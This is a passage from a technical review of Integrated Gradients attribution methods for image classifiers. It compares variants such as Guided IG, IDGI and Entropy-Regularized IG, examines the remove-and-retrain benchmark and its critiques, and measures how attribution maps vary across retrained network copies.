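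They also measured attributions along closed routes, from a photograph through two random images and back, and argued that every pixel's score should then be zero because each route has a reverse that cancels it. Guided IG's mean squared error was about four or five times smaller than IG's on two of the three networks and 3.6 times smaller on the third. This shows that Guided IG's scores depend less on detours, but not that they are steady when the photograph changes.

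Choosing the path from the gradients can create instability, even when the function is smooth. Suppose f = x₁·x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0). At (2, 1.99), IG splits the output of 3.98 evenly between the two features. Guided IG moves x₁ first because its derivative, x₂, is slightly the smaller of the two after the first tiny step. x₁ reaches 2 while x₂ is still near zero, so x₁ receives almost none of the output, and x₂ receives nearly all of it when it moves. At (1.99, 2) the order reverses and x₁ receives nearly everything, whereas IG's scores are the same at both inputs.

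Later measurements suggest that this matters in practice. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) compared maps of photographs with maps of their JPEG-compressed copies on Inception-v3, and found that Guided IG's maps changed more than IG's. Singhi and Kumari had also noticed that Guided IG maps looked starkly different on a GPU than on a CPU.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested both methods on six image networks, three of them transformers. One of their measures, relative input stability, divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image and keeps the largest value from 50 random perturbations. Guided IG was less stable than IG on four of the six networks. On all six, removing the pixels that Guided IG ranked highest reduced the network's confidence less than removing those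 that IG ranked highest, so Guided IG's ranking was less faithful by that test.

### Gradient components that do not change the output

A third explanation concerns each small step of the path. One can split the step into a move along the gradient and a move at right angles to it. To a first approximation, the sideways move leaves the output unchanged. IG still multiplies it by each pixel's derivative, which produces positive and negative scores that cancel in the total. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, treated these scores as noise and removed them. If g is the gradient at the start of a step and d is the change in output over the step, their method adds

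gᵢ² · d / (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

to the score of feature i. These amounts sum to d, so completeness holds.

For the diagonal ripple, IDGI gives (0, 0) at both inputs, so it removes the jump in the IG scores. It does not remove the swap in max(x₁, x₂), where the gradient is nonzero for only one feature at a time.

But the sideways component can contain real information. For f = 2x₁ − x₂, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1. IG's scores of 2 and −1 match these effects. IDGI gives 0.8 and 0.2, which wrongly suggests that x₂ raises the output. IDGI can also credit a feature that stays at its baseline value. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 0), it gives each feature half the credit, while IG gives it all to x₁. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their method loses linearity, but considered this unimportant for explaining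 a single nonlinear network.

They tested IDGI on 11 networks and reported better scores throughout, both for fit to the annotated object and for insertion. The insertion test restores pixels to a blank image in ranked order and records how fast the network's confidence returns. On Inception-v3, the insertion score rose from 0.348 with IG to 0.478 with IDGI. They did not test stability under input noise.

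Singhi and Kumari repeated most of this work on ten networks. IDGI again improved IG's insertion score on every network, though it slightly worsened two related scores on ResNet152V2. On three networks, it also often worsened the scores of a variant of IG that blurs the image instead of darkening it. They found that IDGI depends more than IG on the number of steps. On DenseNet169, going from 32 to 128 steps raised IDGI's insertion score from 0.268 to 0.388, while IG's rose only from 0.125 to 0.130. This is because IDGI treats the function as linear over each step when calculating how far to move along the gradient.

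Myana and colleagues found that IDGI's relative input stability was 23% to 90% better than IG's across their six networks, which supports the idea that sideways components make IG less stable. But when they searched for the perturbation that changed each map most, IDGI did better than IG on three networks and worse on three.

### Path-Sampled IG and its model of noise

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, proposed averaging IG over many baselines, all drawn from the line between the original baseline and the input. A baseline at position s uses only the gradients between s and the input. The gradient at α therefore counts only for baselines drawn before α. If G(α) is the share of baselines before α, the average is

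PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(α) · ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

When the baselines are spread evenly, G(α) = α, so gradients near the original baseline get little weight and those near the input get almost full weight. The calculation takes no more computation than ordinary IG.

Their proof that the evenly spread version is more stable treats the gradient on the path as a smooth signal plus white noise (random fluctuations that are unrelated at any two points). The variance of a score is then proportional to the average of the squared weight, which is 1 for IG and ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3 for the evenly spread version.

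The weights reduce the noise, but they also shrink the signal. If the useful gradient is constant along the path, the weights halve the signal, while the noise's standard deviation falls only to 1/√3 (58%) of its original value, so the noise grows by 15% relative to the signal. Multiplying every IG score by 0.58 would reduce the variance by the same amount and leave the relative noise unchanged.

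The weighting looks even worse for saturated networks. If the useful gradient is spread evenly over the first 30% of the path and is zero afterwards, the weights on that part average 0.15, so the weighting keeps 15% of the signal and 58% of the noise. Miglani and colleagues did nearly the opposite, keeping the early gradients and discarding the late ones.

The white-noise assumption also conflicts with the correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues reported. Noise that is constant along the path shrinks by the same factor as a constant signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. Kamalov and colleagues tested their prediction on three functions of three variables, adding white noise directly to the gradients, and found variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. This confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about noise in trained networks.

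Path-Sampled IG satisfies linearity and implementation invariance, and it gives a score of zero to features the model ignores. It does not satisfy ordinary completeness, because its scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the sampled baselines.

### Entropy-Regularized IG and the cost of smoothness

Myana and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, Entropy-Regularized IG. Like IDGI, it divides each step's change in output among the features, but with the weights

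wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The score of feature i is wᵢ times the change in output, summed over all steps. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A small τ gives almost all of it to the feature with the steepest gradient, and a very large τ gives every feature the same share. The formula comes from a principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most even weights that keep the weighted average of gᵢ² above a chosen level.

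They derived a stability bound for a straight path. Let K be the largest length the gradient can have, L its Lipschitz constant and D the distance from baseline to input. For a small change η in the input, the map changes by at most about

(K + L·D/2)·‖η‖ + (K²·L·D / 2τ)·‖η‖

The first part comes from changes in how the output rises along the path. The second comes from changes in the weights, and it shrinks as τ grows. For ReLU networks, the result applies only to a slightly smoothed copy of the network.

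The method satisfies completeness because the weights always sum to 1, and implementation invariance because they depend only on gradients, but it does not satisfy linearity. It also gives credit to features that the network ignores, because their gradients are 0 and exp(0) is 1. Adding an ignored feature x₃ to the earlier example, f = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1, 1), shows how the methods differ.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (ignored) | Sum |
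|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG and Guided IG | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| IG up to 90% of the rise | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Path-Sampled IG, even sampling | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| IDGI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG, τ = 3 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG, very large τ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The last row is the smoothest possible map. It satisfies completeness and changes only when the total output difference does, but it contains no information about which feature matters. Smoothing removes differences between scores, whether they come from noise or from the function itself, as with the swap in max(x₁, x₂).

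The experiments showed the same trade-off. As τ increased, the maps became steadily less noisy by the researchers' own measure, but fidelity and fit to the object peaked at a moderate τ and then declined. The researchers chose τ = 3. They reported all three kinds of score for ResNet101, using 200 steps and a black baseline.

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability | Confidence as top pixels are removed | Overlap with object |
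|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.388 | 0.078 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 88.4 | 0.577 | 0.045 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | 0.00009 | 1.07 | 0.327 | 0.162 |

(Lower is better in every column except the last.)

Entropy-Regularized IG is about 8,000 times more stable than IG by max-sensitivity, but only 28 times more stable by relative input stability. The figures differ so much because max-sensitivity here, unlike in the study by Yeh and colleagues, does not adjust for the size of the scores in the map. If the output rises all along the path, the scores of IDGI and Entropy-Regularized IG are all positive and sum to the output difference. IG's scores can be far larger because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so noise also changes them by larger absolute amounts.

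Even the relative measure probably overstates the new method's stability, because every pixel receives a basic share of the credit. This adds a steady layer to the map and makes any change look proportionally smaller. On a vision transformer trained to recognise pet breeds, the new method was less stable than IG, with a relative input stability of 26.0 against 10.2.

The researchers' noise measure, LINV, has the same weakness of depending on the scale of the scores. One version, LINV-C, compares each score with its eight neighbours using a filter that returns zero where the map is flat or slopes evenly. It estimates a noise variance σ² from the squared results and reports −log₁₀ σ², so dividing any map by ten raises the value by 2 without changing the pattern. A second version, LINV-P, estimates the variance from small patches of the map. On ResNet101, LINV-C was 6.6 for IG, 9.4 for IDGI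 and 16.8 for Entropy-Regularized IG, where higher means cleaner. With Entropy-Regularized IG left out, the rank correlation between LINV and max-sensitivity was at least 0.84, but the correlation between LINV and relative input stability was at most 0.23.

The new method had about the same fidelity as IDGI across the six networks. These tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they can't detect a wrong sign or credit given to a feature the network ignores unless the error changes the ranking. Myana and colleagues also tried restoring the sign of the gradient to each weight. On ResNet101, this raised the overlap with the object from 0.162 to 0.251, but it also raised the confidence remaining as top pixels were removed from 0.327 to 0.700. On all six networks, the maps fitted the object better but predicted the network's behaviour less well.

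### Training networks with smoother gradients

One can train a network whose gradients vary less, rather than modify IG, so that IG keeps all its properties. Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error and then trains on the altered image. In a second version, they added a block after the network's first stage that blurs the feature maps and adds the result back to the originals.

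Adversarial training concentrated IG's scores on fewer pixels in all three datasets. It also made attribution maps of clean and noisy images look more alike, and the blurring block increased this similarity further. But IG's relative output stability got worse, with values 27% higher on Fashion-MNIST, 5% higher on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% higher on ImageNette. The blurring block reduced the increase on Fashion-MNIST to 18%. On CIFAR-10 the paper gives two values for the blurred version, 3% above and 2% below ordinary training, so it is unclear whether the block fully offset the increase there.

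The two stability results can both be true. Adversarial training makes a network's output steadier, and relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the output. The ratio can therefore rise even if the map changes less than before.

IG's fidelity, measured by how far accuracy fell when the top-ranked pixels were removed, improved from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, with or without blurring. On ImageNette, fidelity improved from 0.33 to 0.40, or to 0.38 with blurring. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31, or to 0.28 with blurring.

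The networks also became less accurate on ordinary images. Accuracy on ImageNette dropped from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% when blurring was added, and on the other two datasets it dropped by about ten points. The cleaner maps explain these new networks, so they can't show whether the speckle in the original network's map was accurate. In a user study, 65 graduate students rated maps from the blurred networks as the most sufficient and trustworthy, but those were plain gradient maps, not IG maps.

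## The remove-and-retrain benchmark and the dispute over its results

Tests that remove the top-ranked pixels, including several in the previous section, have a weakness because the network never trained on such damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by training new networks on the damaged images. In their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), IG did worse than removing pixels at random. The claim that IG is sensitive to retraining is based on this result.

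### The procedure

ROAR has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use it to compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

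A ranking scores well if accuracy falls a lot, because this means the removed pixels held information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels.

Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. A network trained on clean images correctly classified only 0.5% of the damaged ones, while networks trained on damaged images reached 63.53%. Accuracy on clean images was 76.68%, so most of the drop without retraining came from the unfamiliar look of the damaged images.

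They also tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features. The label is the sign of a hidden signal that enters only four of the features, while a shared random disturbance enters all 16. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that lack the signal. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy still fell quickly, but with retraining it did not fall until those 12 were gone.

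However, the original model does use the 12 features. It subtracts the disturbance they measure from the other four features to recover the signal. A retrained model can do this subtraction with those four features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the 12 features are dispensable, but a faithful explanation of the original model would give them some credit.

For the main experiments, Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and two smaller collections, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. They computed IG with a black baseline and 25 steps, near the low end of the range Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended. The other basic methods were the gradient map and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit. They also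 used two control rankings that did not depend on the network, one random and one from a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

### The results

The table gives the accuracy (%) that Hooker and colleagues report for networks retrained with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking of the pixels.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
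| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| IG | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with IG | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| VarGrad with IG | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |

IG did worse than both the random ranking and the edge filter at all five thresholds on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the gap between IG and random removal grew from 0.5 points with 10% removed to 4.7 points with 90% removed. On Birdsnap, it grew from 4.7 points to 22. Hooker and colleagues describe all three basic methods as consistently worse than random, although in their results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at the 10% threshold on Birdsnap and Food 101.

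Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, made the IG ranking even worse. Averaging 15 IG maps raised the accuracy at 90% removal from 80.87% to 82.90% on Food 101 and from 60.30% to 64.54% on Birdsnap.

Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. If Mᵢ(x + εⱼ) is the score of pixel i in the j-th of J noisy copies, they rank pixels by

SmoothGrad-Squared: (1/J) · Σⱼ Mᵢ(x + εⱼ)²

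VarGrad: the variance of Mᵢ(x + εⱼ) over the J copies

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of a pixel's scores, which equals the variance used by VarGrad plus the square of the average score. The two rankings therefore differ only where the average score is large, and Hooker and colleagues observed that it is usually small. A pixel whose score alternates between 3 and −3 gets 0 from SmoothGrad and 9 from both of the others. A pixel with a steady score of 1 gets 1 from SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, but 0 from VarGrad. VarGrad ranks pixels by how much their scores fluctuate under noise, and it was among the best rankings in the benchmark. This fits a possibility Smilkov and colleagues had left open, that the fluctuating pixels are important to the network.

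IG contributed little to the improvement. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared lowered accuracy to 11% when applied to plain gradients but only to 29% when applied to IG.

### Which network the benchmark judges

Hooker and colleagues computed all the IG scores on one stored copy of the original network for each dataset and never recomputed them on the retrained networks. ROAR therefore tests whether a ranking identifies the information that a new network needs, not whether retraining changes the IG scores.

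A referee for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, suggested training two identical networks with different random seeds and correlating their maps. Hooker and colleagues had used the five runs in each condition to check that accuracy was stable. It was, and the largest variance they reported was 1.52%.

Another referee objected that ROAR does not test whether a map is faithful to the network it is meant to explain. Suppose a network classifies digits using a mark in the corner of the image. A faithful map highlights the mark, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the digit instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores badly, even though users would most want a faithful map for this kind of network.

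Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the scores, but replied that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels carry the same information. On this reasoning, a large drop is evidence for a ranking, but the lack of one, as with IG, is much weaker evidence against it.

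Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used a small example to show that even a good ROAR score may provide no information about the network. Each input consists of two coin tosses, and the label is the result of the first. Some models rely on the first coin and others on the second, and a faithful map always ranks the model's own coin higher. If the model relies on the second coin, ROAR removes that coin and a new model can still read the label from the first, so the faithful map scores poorly. A map that ranks the first coin higher for every model gets a perfect score, because removing that coin leaves no information about the label. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on generating better baselines for IG, likewise treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

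### Redundant pixels

The 63.53% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels shows that images are highly redundant. If two pixels are interchangeable, a new network trained without one of them loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues accepted that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some piece of information is gone. They therefore tested several thresholds, expecting a sharp drop once the last copy was removed.

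The comparison with random removal does not correct for this problem. In an image made of many pairs of identical pixels, a network might use only the first pixel of each pair. A correct map would rank all the first pixels above all the second ones. Removing the top half leaves one pixel from every pair, so no information is lost. Removing half the pixels at random removes both pixels from about a quarter of the pairs, so the random ranking scores better than the correct one.

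Hooker and colleagues conceded that this can happen with models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump, and that one should then recompute the ranking after each retraining. They considered this unnecessary for deep networks, where every feature can contribute to the output. But some features may still contribute very little, and ordinary training doesn't force a network to rely equally on redundant pixels.

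Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used a retraining test that depends less on the random ranking. They retrained once on only the top-ranked pixels and once on an equal number of bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference is positive for a useful ranking and zero for a random one. They applied this test to plain gradients, ranked by absolute size. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels, meaning that pixels with small gradients were more informative than pixels with large ones. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive.

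Shah and colleagues' test still assumes that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They called this its major limitation, though other studies had found that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. To avoid the assumption, they built images in which they knew which part was informative. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half, chosen at random between top and bottom, and an uninformative pattern in the other. Blanking the pattern left almost all predictions unchanged, so the networks did not need it, but the gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted it. When the digit was always in the top half, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

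Shah and colleagues concluded that gradients on one image also mark places where the digit appears in other images. They called this feature leakage and proved that it occurs in a simplified model with one very wide hidden layer. Some of the poor ROAR scores of gradients may therefore reflect a real fault in the maps. Their main experiments did not include IG, and the finding may not apply to it because IG multiplies the averaged gradients by the change in each pixel.

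### The shape of the removed region

Replacing pixels with a fixed colour leaves a visible pattern that can reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map removes pixels on the object's side. The retrained network can then answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high even though the map is good.

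They separated the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels were removed) and x′ the damaged image. I(a; b) is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal beyond the mask, which is what the benchmark should measure. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would add to the damaged image, and it offsets the second. With a fixed fill colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

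To measure how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to IG, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A retrained network could therefore score nearly as well as usual without using the remaining pixels.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD finds their values by solving a system of linear equations. The filled-in images look natural enough that ROAD tests the original network without retraining, which also addresses the complaint that retraining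 evaluates a different network.

Rong and colleagues checked whether different versions of the test ranked eight methods in the same order. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking from removing the most important pixels first had almost no correlation with the ranking from removing the least important first. With the new filling, this correlation rose to 0.59 with retraining and 0.54 without. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new filling also raised the correlation between the rankings with and without retraining from 0.14 to 0.86. Evaluating IG took 42 seconds instead of 100 minutes.

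The new filling also changed how the methods ranked. With the most important pixels removed first and filled with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad applied to IG came last among four versions of IG. With the new filling and retraining, it came first, followed by plain IG, then SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. This reversed the order that Hooker and colleagues found, at least on CIFAR-10. Masks that reveal the class too clearly may explain part of ordinary SmoothGrad's apparent failure.

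ROAD does not correct for another effect of the mask's shape. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while one large hole can hide a whole object. Song and colleagues showed this on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when half the pixels were removed at random, and 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither procedure uses any information about the network, yet the random rectangle would count as an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard.

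They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods and control rankings before removing pixels. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it makes the highlighted regions more compact. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing the maps of its own method made them score as well as the best. In that experiment, when pixels were removed in the order IG ranked them, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone.

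This preference for compact regions puts IG at a disadvantage, because its maps are speckled. It may also account for much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues observed to remove whole objects. When Song and colleagues compared the unblurred maps, a measure of the removed pixels' scatter explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. A ranking that finds the object will also be compact, so this result does not prove that the compact rankings are uninformative. But the ROAR score alone cannot distinguish a ranking that finds the object from one that is merely compact.

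### Pixels with negative scores

IG gives negative scores to pixels that count against a class. ROAR removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest, so it removes these last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that this is a main reason why IG appears to fail, because a new network can use the remaining negative pixels to identify the class.

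Suppose pointed ears are visible in 60% of fox photographs and 50% of dog photographs, with equal numbers of each animal. Someone who looks only at the ears will be right 55% of the time. The ears count slightly in favour of "fox", so a correct map gives them positive scores in fox photographs and negative scores in dog photographs. Removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the ears from the foxes and leaves them on the dogs. Any animal that still has pointed ears must now be a dog, so someone who looks only at the ears will be right 75% of the time.

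Cai and colleagues state this gain in information as a theorem, but the proof relies on an approximation and the gain does not always occur. For example, if the ears were visible in 90% of fox photographs and 30% of dog photographs, accuracy from the ears alone would fall from 80% to 65%. That is still well above the 50% that would remain if the ears had disappeared from every photograph.

A correct map can give negative scores to pixels on the object itself. A network's last step turns class scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Suppose "dog" and "fox" start with equal scores, and a pixel raises the score for "dog" by 1 and the score for "fox" by 2. The probability of "dog" then falls from 50% to 27%. The pixel is evidence for "dog" but gets a negative attribution when attributions are computed for the probability.

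Cai and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to rank pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, so that strongly negative pixels are removed early. The other is to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, in which case a good ranking should leave accuracy high. They also replaced full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training the original network on the altered images. In the most restricted version, they updated only the final layer, using 10% of the images and 10% of the usual training time. This version is about 100 times faster than full retraining and keeps the network much closer to the one the map was meant to explain.

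They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another ten-class photograph collection. The table shows accuracy (%) with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five runs.

| Test | Images | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove highest scores, retrain (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
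| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep highest scores, retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| Remove largest magnitudes, tune final layer (lower is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

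The first three rows reproduce the original finding that every method does worse than random. In the other six, IG ranks first among the three methods. It also ranks first on all three datasets when the top pixels were kept and the network was fine-tuned, whether fine-tuning updated the whole network or only its final layer.

Some of these wins are very narrow. IG's lead over SmoothGrad in the CIFAR-10 keep test is smaller than the variation between runs. In the magnitude test, IG is level with the gradient on STL-10 and slightly worse than random removal on CIFAR-10.

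IG's large win on MNIST is probably weak evidence of what the network learned. The network's accuracy in the magnitude test was 11.35% in every run, which is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set. Evidently the images were blank and the network classified every one as a 1. With a black baseline, IG gives zero to every black pixel, so removing the top 90% erases the whole digit. Ranking the pixels by brightness would do the same without using the network. The keep test on STL-10 is better evidence for IG, because photographs have no such empty background. Keeping IG's top tenth of the pixels gave 72% accuracy, compared with 60% for a random tenth.

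A keep test is biased in favour of rankings whose kept pixels reveal the class by their positions, because this raises accuracy. The leakage that Rong and colleagues found, which makes a map look worse in ROAR, therefore makes it look better in a keep test.

The 2019 results already contained signs of the problem. Hooker and colleagues had also run a keep test. On Birdsnap, networks retrained on only the top tenth of pixels ranked by IG reached 62.6% accuracy, against 37.2% for a random tenth. When they instead removed the top 90%, leaving the bottom tenth, accuracy was 60.3%. Both the top and bottom tenths were far more informative than a random tenth, as one would expect if the bottom tenth held pixels with large negative scores. Hooker and colleagues set the keep test aside because most methods scored about the same on it. Cai and colleagues reply that the wider spread in ROAR came partly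 from mixing rankings that use the sign with rankings that ignore it.

Hooker and colleagues had also squared the scores without averaging over noisy copies, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values. Squaring moved all three basic methods, including IG, from below the random ranking to slightly above it. They suggested that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one. The sign therefore explains why IG did worse than random, but little of the gap between IG and SmoothGrad-Squared, which also squares the scores but did far better. That gap is more likely due to how compact the removed regions are.

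### The failure on a Swin transformer

Cai and colleagues repeated the two tests that tune only the final layer, using ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, a newer type of image network. These are the accuracies (%) with half the pixels removed.

| Network | Test | Random | Gradient | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Keep highest scores (higher is better) | 38.1 | 32.4 | 43.4 | 31.9 | 50.1 |
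| ResNet-50 | Remove largest magnitudes (lower is better) | 38.1 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| Swin | Keep highest scores (higher is better) | 45.4 | 43.3 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| Swin | Remove largest magnitudes (lower is better) | 45.4 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 24.1 | 48.0 |

On ResNet-50, IG clearly beat random removal in both tests. On the Swin transformer, it was only a little better than random at choosing pixels to keep and slightly worse at choosing pixels to remove. Cai and colleagues describe this as a collapse, and their example maps show high scores on empty regions. The sign of the attributions cannot explain this result, because the tests were designed to avoid problems with sign.

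One of the two causes they suggest is saturation. If the output is flat along most of the path, gradients from the flat part dominate the average. They support this by noting that IG scored about the same as the gradient times the input, which uses a single point on the path, so the averaging seems to have added little.

The other is interaction between features, which they illustrate with f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The derivatives are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂). On the straight line from the baseline, x₁ equals x₂, so both derivatives are zero and IG gives each feature a score of 0. A user who relied on these scores would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters, even though setting either one to zero on its own changes the output from 0 to 1.

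Cai and colleagues propose averaging over several paths that leave the straight line. As evidence, they cite a smoothed version of IG that adds noise to the points on the path. Its accuracy in the keep test on the Swin transformer was 68.5%, against 52.0% for IG. But averaging does not help in their own example. If x₁ moves first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back as x₂ moves, so the scores are 1 and −1. If x₂ moves first, they are −1 and 1. The average is again 0 for both. Adding noise to the points on the line also gives 0 for both on average, because the derivatives are positive as often as negative.

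This outcome follows from completeness. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the two scores must sum to 0. Any method that treats the two interchangeable features alike must therefore give each a score of 0. Squaring the scores before averaging avoids the cancellation and gives each feature a score of 1, but the scores no longer sum to the change in output. SmoothGrad-Squared also squares before averaging and loses completeness in the same way.

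## Comparisons of attributions across retrained copies of a network

Several groups have tested directly whether retraining changes IG maps. They train the same network design on the same data with different random seeds (numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data) and compare the networks' IG maps for the same input. On images, IG maps change a lot from one copy to the next, though less than plain gradient maps do. ROAR also retrains networks, but it never computes attributions on the retrained copies.

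### Variation across thirty copies

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand made the most detailed measurements in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023). They trained 30 copies of each of three image networks, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette. The copies differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training images, but reached similar accuracy. For example, the ResNet18 copies on ImageNette all scored between 87.4% and 89.1%.

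For each image, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every pixel's score over the 30 copies, and then the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a map, as before. At a ratio of 1, a single network's map typically differs from the average map by as much as the average map's own length.

| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | ImageNette, VGG19 | ImageNette, ResNet18 | ImageNette, ResNet101 |
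|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| IG | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

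(SHAP estimates Shapley values. To save computation, Woerl and colleagues scored IG on a tenth of the validation images, and SmoothGrad and LIME on 50 images.)

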